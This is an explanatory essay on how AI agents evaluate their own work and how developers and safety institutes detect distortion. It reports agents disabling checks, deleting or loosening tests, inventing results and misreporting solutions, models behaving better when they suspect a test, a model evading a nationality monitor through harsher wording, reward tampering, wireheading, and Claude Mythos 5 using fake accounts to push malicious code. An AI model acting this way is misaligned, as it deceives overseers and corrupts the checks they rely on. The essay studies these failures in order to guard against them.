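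AI developers have begun to borrow the term "double-blind". A developer that has seen a test's questions may train a model on them, even by accident, and a high score then means little. Outside evaluators therefore had to either show the developer their questions or get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot, announced in August 2026, that avoids both. The model answers the questions inside a secure computing environment, and cryptographic checks verify that Google can't see the questions and the evaluators can't see the weights.

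OpenMined, whose software managed the exchange, gives more detail in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An evaluation group called AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on prompts of its own. "Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, since the evaluators know which model they are testing and the model reads each question as it answers. The arrangement protects against a developer that trains to the test, but not against a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it.

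The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has considered hiding information from a model. A model that people train by rating its answers might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what the raters would say. If it knew little about people or its own training, predicting the raters would be harder, and answering honestly might be easier to learn.

Christiano concludes in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that hiding such information from a model probably isn't a good approach. Anything people make contains clues about how they think, and training a model to answer people's questions would teach it how they see the world even if it started with no information about them. More generally, Christiano distrusts any method that is safe only as long as an increasingly capable system never discovers a fixed set of facts. The Darwin Gödel Machine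 provides a small example of the problem, in which agent 114 disabled a check even though the checking program was hidden.

### Honest changes that look like gaming

People usually plan blinding before the work begins. An agent in the middle of a task also has to decide whether to drop information, often when that information makes its work look bad.

Suppose an agent writes a program that adds numbers, and a test checks that 0.1 + 0.2 equals exactly 0.3. Most computers store these decimals approximately and return 0.30000000000000004, so a correct program fails. The usual fix is to accept any answer within a tiny margin, such as a billionth. An agent that makes this change is right to do so, even though it is weakening a test it was failing.

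Or suppose the cleaning robot has a scratch on its lens that looks like a mess wherever it turns. Ignoring that patch of the image raises its score and also makes the score more accurate, unless there is a real mess in the patch.

Outliers are a harder case. If nine pressure readings are 5 and the tenth is 50, the average is 9.5 with the 50 and 5 without it. The agent should discard the 50 if someone misplaced a decimal point, but if the pressure really did jump, that is the most important reading of the ten.

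An agent may also learn that its standard was wrong. A robot that has been counting dark shapes in the carpet's pattern as messes should stop counting them. Revising a standard can lower a score too, as it did when Xie's Evaluator discounted the useless graphics-card records. A frozen rubric like the ones Lyu and colleagues use would prevent honest revisions as well as self-serving ones.

### Five questions about missing information

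There are several questions we might ask to separate these acts from self-blinding:

1. Did the agent choose to drop the information before it knew the result?
2. Would it have dropped the same information if that had been favourable?
3. Does the information bear on the question the agent is judging?
4. Who chose to withhold it?
5. Can other people still recover it?

Timing matters because someone who has seen the results can try several ways of cleaning the data and keep the most flattering. If each of 20 ways has an independent 5% chance of making useless work look good, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Choosing the method in advance prevents this. But people usually discover that a test is broken when it gives a failing result, so a strict rule against changing the method after seeing results would rule out most repairs. It would also allow the agent to refuse to inspect its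 product, since the agent makes that choice before there are any results.

Checking whether an agent also questions favourable results reveals a bias that checking timing can miss. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 test results are wrong, with ten false failures and ten false passes. If the agent investigates only its failures, it may correct all ten false failures, but the false passes will remain. An honest agent would be as suspicious of a surprising pass as of a surprising failure.

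Still, checking only the failures is sometimes right. A test that relies on a slow network might fail one time in ten for a sound program and every time for a faulty one. Rerunning it only after a failure reduces false alarms from 10% to 1% and lets no faulty program through. The criterion also fails to catch a robot that shuts its eyes, because the robot stops seeing clean floors as well as dirty ones.

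Relevance explains why a model may hide a job applicant's race from itself but an agent shouldn't delete a failing test. It doesn't explain why the physicists could hide their clock's frequency from themselves, since the frequency bore directly on the answer. They needed it eventually, and knowing it would have done harm only while they were still making choices. Relevant information can even be worth leaving out for good. Kornhauser mentions a rule of thumb in which one compares two options on the most important feature and considers the next only if they tie. Such rules ignore facts that seem to matter, yet they are sometimes more accurate than rules that use those facts.

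In a drug trial, as Kornhauser points out, the experimenter chooses what other people won't know. This separation is useful because a doctor can't pick which facts to miss. But the physicists chose their own ignorance, as does a teacher who covers the names on exam papers before marking them. Having someone else choose isn't always safer, either. Global-Tech's subsidiary hid its copying from its lawyer, which made the lawyer's opinion worthless. It seems to matter more whether the party choosing stood to gain from a particular verdict.

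If the information is kept where others can find it, they can undo a bad decision. A scientist who lists discarded readings in an appendix lets readers put them back, and an agent that saves the old version of a test lets a reviewer restore it. But this only helps if someone looks. A person could still have read agent 114's log, but a program did the scoring. Permanent deletion can also be honest, as when a researcher destroys patients' names to protect their privacy.

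The table applies the five questions to six cases. I​n every column, "yes" counts in favour of honesty.

| Case | Chosen before the result? | Same if favourable? | Irrelevant to the question? | Chosen by someone other than the judge? | Recoverable by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: an experimenter keeps doctors from knowing who got the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest: physicists hide their clock's frequency from themselves | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
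| Honest: an agent repairs a broken test and saves the old version | No | Yes, if it notices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaming: an agent refuses to inspect its product | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, by inspecting it |
| Gaming: an agent deletes a failing test | No | No | No | No | Only if a copy survives |
| Gaming: a company hides its copying from its lawyer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Even together, the five columns don't separate the honest cases from the others, because the physicists and the agent that refuses the inspection get the same answer in every column. But the physicists looked up the frequency before reporting a result, whereas the agent ships its product without ever looking. We could therefore also ask whether the missing information is revealed before anyone relies on the verdict. That wouldn't replace the other questions, since a reviewer may never need to learn an author's name.

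### Why one edit can be a repair or a cheat

Answering these questions requires knowing more about the agent than its edits show. In the test that accepts any sum within a margin, a margin of a billionth is clearly a repair, while 0.5 would let almost any small sum pass. A margin of 0.01 is fine for a rough estimate but would hide one-cent errors in a bill. Even an agent that chose 0.01 for a bill may have misjudged the task rather than tried to get a bad program past the test.

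An evaluator can avoid the question of intent by relying on rules. AISI's tests for cheating use an automated monitor to check a model's reasoning and actions against the task's rules. Its staff refined the monitor to reduce false positives and used cases identified by hand to estimate how much it misses. Rules work well for acts they clearly cover. But if they forbid changing tests, an honest repair counts as cheating, and if they allow changes, an edit that ruins a test may not be counted as cheating.

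A bad edit to a test makes the grade unreliable whatever the agent's intent, but the intent helps predict what the agent will do next. Locking the test files may solve the problem if the agent loosens tests out of habit, but an agent that loosens them because they lower its score will probably look for another way to raise it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar problem with deception, using a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. It can be hard to tell a learned habit from a bluff from behavior alone. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining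 gets it into the garden.

In one of their AI examples, a model summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it.

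### Changing one fact at a time

One way to investigate is counterfactual testing, in which the tester changes one fact about a situation and sees whether the agent's conduct changes too. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dog's owner could act sceptical. A dog that keeps whining is probably following a habit, since it isn't responding to what its owner believes.

We can use the same method on an agent that edits tests. Suppose its program charges $0.31 for an item and a test checks for $0.30. The instructions require adding a one-cent fee, so the program is right and the test is out of date. An honest agent would update the test, but so would one that only wanted to pass. Each other row in this table changes one fact.

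| What the tester changes | What an honest agent does | What an agent protecting its score does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Updates the test | Updates the test |
| The instructions no longer mention a fee, so the program is wrong | Corrects the program | May change the test |
| The test no longer counts towards the agent's score | Updates the test or reports it | Has no reason to bother |
| The program leaves out the fee, so it wrongly passes | Corrects the program and the test | Leaves both alone |

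The last row is probably the most revealing, because the honest agent has to make extra work for itself to give up a pass. But this depends on the agent noticing the mistake, and a careless agent would leave both alone too. The tester would need to compare this case with one in which the same mistake made the program fail. If the agent found the mistake only when it caused a failure, carelessness alone wouldn't explain the difference.

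A model can behave differently each time it runs, so the tester has to compare rates over many runs. A small change to the instructions may also alter more than the tester intended. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt meant to induce lying can change what the model appears to believe, in which case its false answer may be sincere. If the prompt sets up a fictional scene that encourages deception, the model may just be playing a role.

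### When the model suspects a test

A tester can also change whether the model thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tried this on Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, using a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the test's developer has planted or left open. Some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

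| Model | Runs with a shortcut, without the line | Runs with a shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line removed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's shortcuts but made little difference to Fable 5.1. With 100 runs per condition, for example, a drop of 4 points could easily be chance, but a drop of 27 almost certainly wouldn't be.

The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Such tests are expensive, so it covers only one change of wording, which the author picked as the most telling from an earlier set of experiments. The line is also much more blatant than anything a model would normally read. The post's original title called the model "very, very paranoid", but the author became less sure of that after a reader's comment.

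The drop has at least two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, or it may take the line as information about the task, as a builder who hears that the client will inspect the method might take more care over it. If a line saying that real customers depended on the work reduced shortcuts just as much, the model would seem to be responding to the stakes rather than to the test.

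Other results in the same post suggest that a low cheating rate in a honeypot can mislead. On a broader benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. At first, peralice thought the grader had flagged some of these runs by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code. On another task, Fable 5.2 exploited flaws that nobody had planted as bait. Overall, peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

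Models can consider whether they are being tested without an extra line prompting them to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and could believe it without acting differently.

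A figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on conduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, a judge model found signs inside the audited model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. The post distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not one expects a test. A fully aware model could be perfectly invariant, and its test results would then be as informative as if it suspected nothing.

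If a model isn't invariant, its suspicions distort even the runs that testers use as a baseline. Suppose Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 7% of runs whenever it was sure it was under test, and was already sure of this in a share s of the runs without the extra line. If c is its rate in the remaining runs, then

0.34 = 0.07s + c(1 − s).

If it was never sure, c is 34%. If it was sure half the time, c is 61%, so the honeypot would have understated its rate in ordinary work by nearly half. On these assumptions, s can't have been more than about 0.71, because a higher value would put c above 100%.

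An agent's suspicion that it is being evaluated can also hide the differences that counterfactual testing looks for. Suppose an agent protecting its score changes a sound test in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never does so when it suspects an evaluation. If it suspects one in half of its runs, the tester will see it change the test 30% of the time. If it suspects one in 96% of them, the rate will be 2.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest agent's occasional mistakes. The fact that the tester varies might also arouse suspicion. An out-of-date test, or an announcement that a test doesn't count, could look like bait, and the tester might then attribute the effect of the suspicion to the changed fact. Drug trials have a similar difficulty when patients guess from the side effects which treatment they are getting.

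Testers learn much of what a model suspects by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping that reasoning available to monitors because it has provided much of the evidence of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. UK AISI finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

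Experts can disagree about what an agent's good behaviour indicates even when they have access to its reasoning. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

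Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, even when a model says it thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

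Believing that a victim is fictional is convenient for an agent that wants to finish its task, and here the model's own answers sometimes contradicted that belief. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

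## What integrity of self-evaluation would require

Counterfactual tests and monitors can catch an agent that has already distorted its own evaluation. A designer can also set up the evaluation so that there are fewer ways to distort it. Six requirements would help:

1. The verdict concerns the world, not the agent's belief about it.
2. The agent cannot selectively erase or rewrite the evidence about its work.
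3. Its grade does not set its reward.
4. It answers for what it could cheaply have found out.
5. The standard in force before a change decides whether the change is acceptable.
6. Someone else can check the verdict.

### A verdict about the world

An agent gains nothing by closing its eyes if its score depends on whether the floor is clean. It also gains nothing by avoiding an inspection if the company penalizes it for every fault that is discovered. Rules for agents should therefore name outcomes, as in "do not ship faulty products", and leave out the word "knowingly".

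A designer can test a scoring rule by imagining two agents that ship the same faulty product, one aware of the fault and the other not. If the rule scores them differently, it rewards ignorance. People may still want to know which agent acted knowingly, because that helps predict what each will do next. They can record this separately from the score the agent tries to raise.

This requirement removes a reason for the agent to blind itself but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Some evaluator still has to infer the state of the world from evidence, and an agent that concludes "the program works" from test results it invented is still making a judgment about the world.

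### Evidence the agent cannot erase

An agent can delete a failing test, invent a result or strip markers from a log only if it can write to the evidence. The simplest protection is to have a separate program run the tests and keep the log, which the agent can read and comment on but not change. The program can expose later changes by storing a short fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who alters entry 40 must then recalculate every fingerprint from there on to hide the change, and a reviewer who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice that it no longer matches.

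Agents have to discard some information because a long session produces more than they can keep. Discarding is safe if the rule for what to discard doesn't depend on whether a test passed. Deleting all test output after 30 days treats passes and failures the same way, but deleting only output that looks like "noise" may not.

A perfect log of test runs still omits tests that never ran. If an agent runs 20 tests from a set of 100 and all of them pass, the log will accurately show 20 passes. A reviewer also needs the full list of tests to see that the agent skipped 80.

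### A grade that does not set the reward

A capable agent may find a way to alter even a well-guarded record. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) examines how to train an agent that can influence every channel through which it gets feedback. The experiments used simulated agents that collected apples and predate today's language-model agents, but the method shows how to remove a motive for tampering while the agent remains able to tamper.

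In ordinary training, an agent gets feedback on each action it takes. If an action inflates the feedback, training reinforces that action. Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions at each step, independently of each other. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only that rating changes its future behaviour.

Suppose the cleaning robot can either mop, which its supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. At the start of training, the robot chooses each action half the time.

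| Training method | Average rating it receives for mopping | Average rating it receives for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the robot presses it half the time whichever action it is asking about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average and mopping still has the higher rating.

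Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally. Let δ(k) be the true rating of the action k that the agent asks about, c the amount that its actual behaviour adds to the rating, and π(k) its probability of choosing k. The average change to the agent's settings is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)].

Since the agent chose the two actions independently, the part containing c equals E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)]. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't affect what the agent learns, on average.

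In the main experiment, a simulated agent collected apples in a room where physical blocks stored its feedback. It could change the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
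| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval. The agent considered only the rating of its next action, so it had no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last 6% was probably accidental, since an agent that couldn't reach its feedback disturbed the blocks just as often. A second version, based on Q-learning, reduced tampering less, from 26% to 12%.

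Penalizing detected tampering failed, although the detector had worked well on an agent trained without the penalty. The agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that some actions could be "self-aggrandizing", raising only their own rating. If the robot's button added 10 only to ratings of pressing the button, pressing would average 5 and mopping 1. Talking a supervisor into liking persuasion would be self-aggrandizing in the same way. The method also needs a supervisor who can accurately rate an action that the agent hasn't taken, which is hard for complex work. In the experiments, a network trained on secure feedback provided these ratings.

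#### Rewarding an honest report

A developer can reward a language model's work separately from the model's account of that work. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method, which OpenAI tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers a request as usual and is then told to write a confession. The confession lists everything the answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can earn reward by admitting it.

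In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not reliably meet those lengths. It then wrote in its confession that it had not complied.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones where the model followed its instructions, so 4.4% is not the share of violations it hid. The model would have failed to confess 22% of its violations if it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, but only 5.5% if it had broken them in 80%.

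A model could game its confessions too, because the judge usually doesn't know whether the model complied and might reward a convincing false account. OpenAI tested a version of this problem by having a weak judge grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge with answers that appeared more accurate while becoming less accurate. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

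OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is generally easier for a model than inventing a coherent story that will satisfy a judge. This assumption depends on the model's abilities relative to the judge's, and it may stop holding as models get better at writing plausible accounts. If the judge gave credit for admissions, a model might also learn to confess to vague failings every time. The experiment is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but OpenAI calls it a proof of concept, with limited computation and data.

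A confession may also have consequences later, even if training rewards it separately. If a company uses confessions to decide which models to retrain or withdraw, a model that understands this could have a reason not to confess.

When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood its instructions or not noticed its mistake. A self-blinding agent would fail in the same way, because an agent that never ran a difficult test can honestly report that it knows of no faults.

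#### A judge with nothing at stake

Another way to separate grades from rewards is to use a judge that gains nothing from any verdict. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a judge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They work mainly at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safe by design. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true and takes no actions. It could estimate how likely a coding agent's program was to fail, with no stake in whether the company used the program.

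Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to make it disinterested. The first is that data labels separate facts from claims. If an agent writes that its tests passed, the data records only that the agent wrote this. The Predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the tests passed. This would help guard against invented test results like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The other feature is consequence invariance. Training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after people act on an answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of each move depends on the Predictor's published forecast, so a Predictor with a preference could steer the marker. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it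 can't steer the marker to +5 from both directions, because it would then have to pull equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. But it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't rule out every preference.

The safety argument concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

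P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof is short, and the argument depends mainly on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause serious harm, it would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

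Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 held that belief, the share would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues expect such a broad error to hurt a Predictor's fit to the training objective, so training might remove it. The safety would then come from training rather than from the rarity of coordinated errors. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice, and a search for dangerous Predictors could show that R is large but could not prove that it is small.

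Bengio and colleagues leave much to the code around the Predictor. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. People must define the harm, set the limit, make sure that withholding an answer is safe, and consider whether many small, acceptable increases could add up to a large one. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes due to limited data or computation, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also don't give a finished method for labelling the data.

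LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the wider system as a generator of ideas and a neutral estimator, the Predictor, that checks them. The generator could still skew the evaluation by choosing what to ask. If a coding agent asks only about the parts of its program that work, the Predictor's honest answers will make the whole program look better than it is.

### Answering for what was cheap to find out

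A judge can close this gap by holding the agent responsible for faults it could easily have found. Suppose a fault in a program would waste 600 minutes of its customers' time, and a test has a 5% chance of revealing such a fault, which the agent could then fix. Running the test would save customers 30 minutes on average. If the test takes one minute, the agent should be held responsible for any fault it would have revealed, but skipping it would be reasonable if it takes three days. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar rule for negligence in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent.

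This requirement covers refusing to inspect as well as the habit of running 20 easy tests in place of one hard one. It would also improve confessions. A developer could ask a model to list the checks it could have run but didn't, with roughly how much effort each would take, and then run a random sample of them. The model would gain little by skipping a revealing check if the developer might run it anyway.

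Hindsight makes the standard hard to apply fairly. Once a fault appears, the check that would have caught it looks obvious. But if there were 1,000 one-minute checks and the agent had an hour, it could have run at most 60. A judge should assess whether the agent chose sensibly among them, given what it knew. A judge that ignores this will teach agents to run far too many checks, or to leave checks off the list.

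### The old standard judges the new one

An agent that can revise its own standard can give itself a good grade by lowering the standard. To prevent this, a designer can require the agent to judge each revision by the standard it already has. A frozen rubric is a simple version of this rule, and an agent that scores plans by its present values applies the same rule when it considers changing itself.

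*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest form of this requirement. Before a Gödel machine rewrites any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, it must prove that the rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. Its proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, knowledge of its environment, and utility function.

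This protects the machine's standard even if the standard is bad. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of future rewards, which reach the machine as inputs. If such a machine could prove that taking control of those inputs would yield more reward, it would rewrite itself to do so, and this wireheading would follow its original standard exactly.

The machine must also reject any improvement it can't prove useful, so systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes on benchmarks instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. A high score therefore supports a change less strongly than a proof would.

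#### What an agent cannot prove about itself

An agent that acts only on proofs might want to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what it can prove. The theorem applies to any formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and describe its own proofs. If such a system proves "if this system proves P, then P is true", it also proves P.

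The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that P is not provable in the original one. If the original system can't prove P, assuming that P is false leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Adding the assumption that P is false can only make the system inconsistent if the original system already proved P.

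Suppose the cleaning robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It plans to leave tomorrow's decisions to a later version of itself that uses the same axioms and rule. It can't foresee every action it will take tomorrow, so it looks for a general guarantee that any action the later version proves safe is safe.

That guarantee would cover every action, including mixing bleach with acid in a closed room, which produces a poisonous gas. By Löb's theorem, if the robot can prove "if mixing them is provably safe, then it is safe", it can also prove that mixing them is safe. A robot that could prove the guarantee could therefore prove every action safe, so its proofs would not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

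The robot could check each of the later version's actions itself, but then it would not be delegating anything. Or it could give the later version weaker axioms, which its own stronger axioms can show to be sound, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Some changes avoid the difficulty, such as new code that provably does the same thing as the old code in less time.

#### Trust without proof

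Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it creates later versions of itself that keep its important properties. Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for such agents, which the LessWrong entry *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle.

An agent may avoid the obstacle by settling for a high probability where it can't have a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers tile. The result assumes an agent that already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real agent does. A later technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if the agent is slightly wrong about what its later self will choose. The error carries over into its judgment of the change without growing, but the agent can tile only if the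 error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

Logical induction deals more directly with agents that haven't had time to work everything out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published this method in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. An agent could use it to estimate whether its program will ever crash, for example. Such an agent comes to trust its later judgment in a limited sense. Eventually, when it learns that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement roughly that probability right away. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, says these agents aren't perfectly rational but avoid a class of easily recognised inconsistencies, and mentions a limited tiling result for them.

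These results help show when an agent can expect its later versions to keep its standard, but not whether that standard is correct. If a robot's standard ignores coffee stains, the robot can pass that standard on perfectly, and every later version will ignore them too. Judging changes by the old standard prevents an agent from lowering its standard for convenience, but someone outside the agent has to be able to correct a standard that was wrong from the start.

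### A verdict someone else can check

Outside checks can catch mistakes that an agent would never notice, but each checker may need its own checker. This regress can stop where checking is much easier than doing the work. Finding a proof may take years, but a short program can check each step. Schmidhuber's machine uses this fact by adding lines to a proof only through a few instructions that never produce an incorrect theorem. People would still have to examine the axioms, because a valid proof based on a false description of the office may still leave the floor dirty.

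Most work has no such simple check. Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of faults. But if half of the faults each one misses are missed by all three, together they will miss about 5%, and adding a hundred more checkers with the same weakness would hardly reduce that.

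Critics have raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for its models. A variant of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also investigated Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. These models share much of their training, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

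Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that favouritism wasn't a large factor. The critics reply that this test detects favouritism prompted by a label, but not errors that the two models share. They are right, though a shared origin doesn't show that any particular score was wrong. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested the model, but on fewer scenarios. Anthropic could learn more by having another developer's model score the same transcripts and people then study the cases where the judges disagreed.

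Checkers can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could let the test fail, or stop and report it. In some experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

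Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 4% after seeing only honest work. Results for other models varied widely. In a separate experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

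The automatic check had made one mistake, accepting a program because it passed a bad test, and other agents then took the verdict as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Cheating also continued under a better reviewer, an AI that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat may also spread because it shows agents a method that works, however it is labeled.

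Vaid's agents could still see that the test was wrong, so they weren't blinding themselves. But a team that reviews its own work would be vulnerable to the same effect. If every reviewer can see that an earlier reviewer accepted something, ten approvals may be little better evidence than one. Reviewers should therefore reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Vaid also recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

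### Where the requirements conflict

Holding an agent responsible for faults can discourage honest reports. Suppose a company deducts 60 points for each faulty product the agent ships, but finds only one in ten of the faults the agent doesn't report. The agent then loses 6 points on average for a fault it hides, and 60 for a fault it confesses if the company penalizes confessed faults. Exempting confessed faults would remove this incentive to hide them, but the agent could then ship anything it liked and avoid the penalty by confessing afterwards. The company could instead choose a random tenth of its products before reading any confessions, inspect those thoroughly, and penalize only the faults it finds there. The agent would then expect to lose 6 points per fault whether or not it confessed, and the company could use the confessions to repair the other products.

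A verdict about the world may also be impossible for anyone else to check. A reviewer can easily confirm that a program passes its tests today, but not that other programmers will still understand it in five years. If designers accept only verdicts that others can confirm, they may push agents back towards scoring what is easy to measure.

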